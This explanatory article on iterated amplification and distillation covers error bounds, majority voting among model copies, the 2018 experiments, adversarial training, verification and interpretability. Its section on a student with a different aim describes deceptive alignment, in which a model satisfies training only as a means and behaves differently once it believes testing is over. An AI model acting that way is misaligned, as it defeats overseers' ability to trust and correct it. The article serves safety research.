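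Critics also dispute the assumption about teams. A large team may understand things that none of its members understands, so the members can't apply their values to those things. Similarly, someone who writes Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing the language, can't use it to order a dish they like. Christiano replies that a harmful aim has to come from a specific optimisation process and does not appear merely because a system has many parts.

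The student does not have to match its teacher exactly. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written with Christiano's guidance, requires the model to behave acceptably on every input and perform well on average. Under this standard, an assistant may sometimes write a clumsy email, but it must never send its user's passwords to a stranger.

Average agreement can be enough when no single action is catastrophic, because engineers can find mistakes and retrain the model. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues call this the low-stakes case in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), and contrast it with the high-stakes case, where the worst failure matters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the problem of aligning advanced AI into these two parts: giving a good training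 signal for actions that are hard to judge, and avoiding catastrophes. Amplification addresses the training signal but does not by itself prevent a catastrophe.

As with the industrial controllers, even very rare failures add up. If each of a model's decisions has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the model will probably cause one within a million decisions, even if it agrees with its teacher almost perfectly on average.

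### How errors build up

Let eₙ be the probability that the model from round n gives a bad answer to one of the hardest questions it has learned to handle. Suppose that the team's answer is bad if any of its m sub-answers is bad, that the person makes no mistakes, and that distillation adds an error with probability δ. The chance that at least one of the m sub-answers is bad is at most m times the chance for each, so

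eₙ₊₁ ≤ m · eₙ + δ.

If m = 5 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 after the first round, then 0.006, 0.031 and 0.156. It reaches 0.781 in the fifth round and is above 1, and so useless, in the sixth. In general,

eₙ ≤ δ · (mⁿ − 1)/(m − 1).

The fraction is the number of people the model stands in for, and each adds another chance of a copying error. To keep the bound below 1% for ten rounds with m = 5, δ would have to be below about four in a billion. By the same calculation as for the controllers, confirming that by testing would take more than 700 million trials without a failure.

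The real error could grow more slowly than the bound, because some bad sub-answers don't affect the final answer and the person may notice when two sub-answers conflict. The bound depends on how many times a question has to be split, not directly on the number of training rounds. If the person can answer a question without help, the error stays at δ however long training continues.

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for most of its rounds of search and distillation, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates at about 1,960. But every game of Go ends with a score determined by the rules, which lets training correct errors. IDA has no such outside score, and Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference from expert iteration.

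Distribution shift can also make the real error larger than the recursion suggests, because the person may ask sub-questions that were rare in the model's training.

### Voting and shared mistakes

One way to reduce errors is to put each question to several copies and take the majority answer. If three copies are each wrong with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability at most

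3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003. Voting on every sub-answer would also stop the error from growing with each round. With m = 5 and δ = 0.001, the error would stay at about 0.001.

Independence is a strong assumption for copies that share weights. If half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong, voting cannot bring the error rate below 0.5%. Voting also makes errors more frequent on questions that a copy usually gets wrong. If each of three copies gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority gives it 65% of the time.

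Even different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

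*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may partly explain why the majority did worse. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

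Voting works much better on small, routine steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A system that gets 1% of steps wrong would be expected to fail after about 100 steps. The researchers split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps, had the models vote on each, and flagged suspect responses to reduce correlated errors. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. It used amplification without distillation, and every step of the puzzle has a definite right answer.

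Questions about a transit system have many acceptable answers, so good copies may not agree on one. Christiano has suggested having three copies discuss a question, each propose an answer, and vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals. If a model picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and its copies can't tell the bad answer from the good ones, the error rate stays at 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a bad copy much more capable than the others could mislead them.

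### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial tasks. A hand-written program took the person's place and split each question into simpler ones. For example, it split the question of where an item ends up after 12 repetitions of the same shuffle into where the item is after 6, and then where an item in that position would be after another 6. The program could also look up basic facts, such as where a single shuffle sends an item.

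A second network learned to imitate the program, so the researchers had to call the program less often. This network and copies of the student then produced the answers the student trained on. The student never saw the true answers to the full questions.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where is this item after k shuffles (k below 64)? | 7,000 |
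| Linked definitions | What is the value of this variable, given 64 definitions that may refer to one another? | 6,000 |
| Pattern search | What do the values of all entries matching this pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network of 64 points? | 24,000 |
| Connected groups | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | 20,000 |

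For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of student directly on true answers, which took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the student learned all five tasks using, at worst, modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Learning to split a question took far fewer examples than learning to answer it.

In the shuffling task, the student was less accurate than the team it was copying at every level of difficulty. The team was slightly less accurate than the student had been one level down, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. The error recursion predicts this pattern, but the task is an easy case for it. Each question needs only two answers from the student, and the hardest questions involve five levels, so a δ of 0.001 would give an error bound of 3.1%.

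The experiments did not test most of the safety argument, including whether people can split up real problems and whether a model can learn to do it from them. The test questions were new but covered the same range of sizes as the training questions. The researchers had also chosen the training questions so that every likely sub-question was reasonably common, and they note that in a realistic setting the system's designer would have to arrange this. The tasks also involved no value judgements that a student could fail to copy.

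Christiano and colleagues also point out that the student may solve a task in a completely different way from the team. They see this as an advantage, because splitting a problem into independent parts can be inefficient. But it also means the student can learn a shortcut, as some of the small transformers did, even if the team's method is careful.

### A student with a different aim

In the error recursion, failures are accidents. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers models that internally search for outputs that score highly on some objective. A student of this kind can perform well in training because its objective happens to call for the behaviour that training rewards. Training selects a model by its outputs, so it does not directly control which objective the model uses.

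Suppose a model learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" lead to the same behaviour in these mazes. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, a model that had learned to go to something red would skilfully find its way to the box.

A student that has learned a shortcut is often less competent on new inputs, whereas a student with a different aim may remain fully competent and use its abilities for the wrong purpose. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the student understands the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to its own aim. It could agree with its teacher throughout training and testing, then behave differently once it had reason to think both were over. Voting among copies of the student would not help, because they would share its aim.

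Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to argue that training on varied tasks favours internal search. Suppose that training can apply a total amount P of optimisation, and that building a search of strength x into the model uses up f(x) of it. Training spreads the rest over N kinds of situation, while the search can adapt to whichever situation arises. The optimisation available in each situation is therefore

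(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and a stronger search becomes more worthwhile. IDA needs a student that can answer a very broad range of questions, so N is large. But the student also has to answer quickly, which favours stored rules of thumb over search. If a search develops, the time limit may favour a simpler aim that usually coincides with the intended one, because it takes computation to work out what the intended aim requires. The argument is theoretical, and according to the paper, the systems of 2019 did not have this problem in a dangerous form.

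In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment and one of Christiano's. They think the training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from a person, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts disaster has to show that each step leading to it is plausible.

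Their conclusion applies most directly to the first round of IDA, in which the model imitates a person. In later rounds it imitates a person working with many copies of the model, and it may eventually be too small to match such a team. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead train the model to maximise a reward defined by the team's judgements. A model trained this way might find answers that exploit flaws in those judgements, which is the kind of problem IDA was meant to avoid.

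Imitation may also fail to capture how people learn. A person who works on an unfamiliar problem for several weeks can develop new ideas. A model trained on that person's past answers may reproduce what they knew but not their ability to learn, and researchers disagree about whether better imitation methods could reproduce it.

### Guarding against rare failures

Christiano treats worst-case behaviour as a separate problem, and in 2018 he discussed adversarial training, verification and interpretability as approaches to it. He thinks they are much more likely to work with an overseer that is more capable than the student and can recognise a catastrophic answer, and he hopes amplification can provide such an overseer.

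In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the student fail, and the student then trains on them. The search may miss failures that turn up in use. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. KataGo's developers ran into a version of this problem when new attackers kept finding variants of the attacks KataGo had trained against.

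Ziegler and colleagues tried adversarial training on a filter meant to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People used a software tool to help them look for harmful passages that the filter let through, and the researchers then trained the filter on what they found. Such a filter can be very cautious because the story generator can always produce another continuation. But a student in IDA has to give useful answers, so it can't reject everything doubtful.

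Verification means proving that no input leads to a catastrophic output. Engineers have done this for small control networks, but it requires a precise definition of failure, which nobody has for "acting against the user's wishes". Christiano suggests using a trusted slow model as the definition and proving that the fast student never departs from it in a dangerous way. The verified student could then join the next team, whose answers would define failure in the next round. The first slow model would still need some other guarantee. Verification could also require too much computation, since many methods need to check the definition a vast number of times, and here each check means running the slow system.

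Christiano expects a harmful aim to leave signs in a model's computation even while the model behaves well. To do serious harm deliberately, a model has to use its abilities, and training develops only abilities that the model uses on training inputs. Researchers might therefore find these signs through interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, without finding the input that triggers the harm. But if they repeatedly train away whatever they find, they may remove only the failures they can understand. The amplified team could help examine a student too complex for people to follow, provided its own copies are already trustworthy.

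Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without having to find an input that makes it fail. One motivation is deceptive alignment, because adversarial training may never find the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves.

### Current uses of the idea

When OpenAI announced the 2018 experiments, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from people. Much of the later experimental work has instead studied debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposals for supervising advanced AI, but the earlier experiments it cites are all about debate. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) identifies people's difficulty in splitting up complex tasks as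 an obstacle and suggests that reasoning models could learn to split them instead.

Amplification also remains one part of broader safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes reducing questions that are too hard for people to supervise to ones they can. It treats robust training, the use of the resulting judgements to build a system that behaves well, as a separate task. Even with a good slow overseer, the student's behaviour on new inputs therefore needs its own solution.

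Other developers use the loop mainly to make models more capable. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced language models trained with a method the company calls iterated distillation and amplification and describes as an alignment strategy. In its amplification step, extra computation replaces the person working with assistants. For example, the model may write a chain of thought, check its answers or sample several responses. It then trains on the results.

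Deep Cogito's stated goal in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) is for the model to guess the outcome of its own reasoning without carrying it out. In reasoning mode, the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, outperformed the original DeepSeek R1 and matched an updated version while using 60% shorter reasoning chains. These results suggest that distillation can make a language model's reasoning more efficient. But the company reported benchmark scores and did not measure how often the model's direct answers match those it gives after reasoning, or test for rare, harmful failures.
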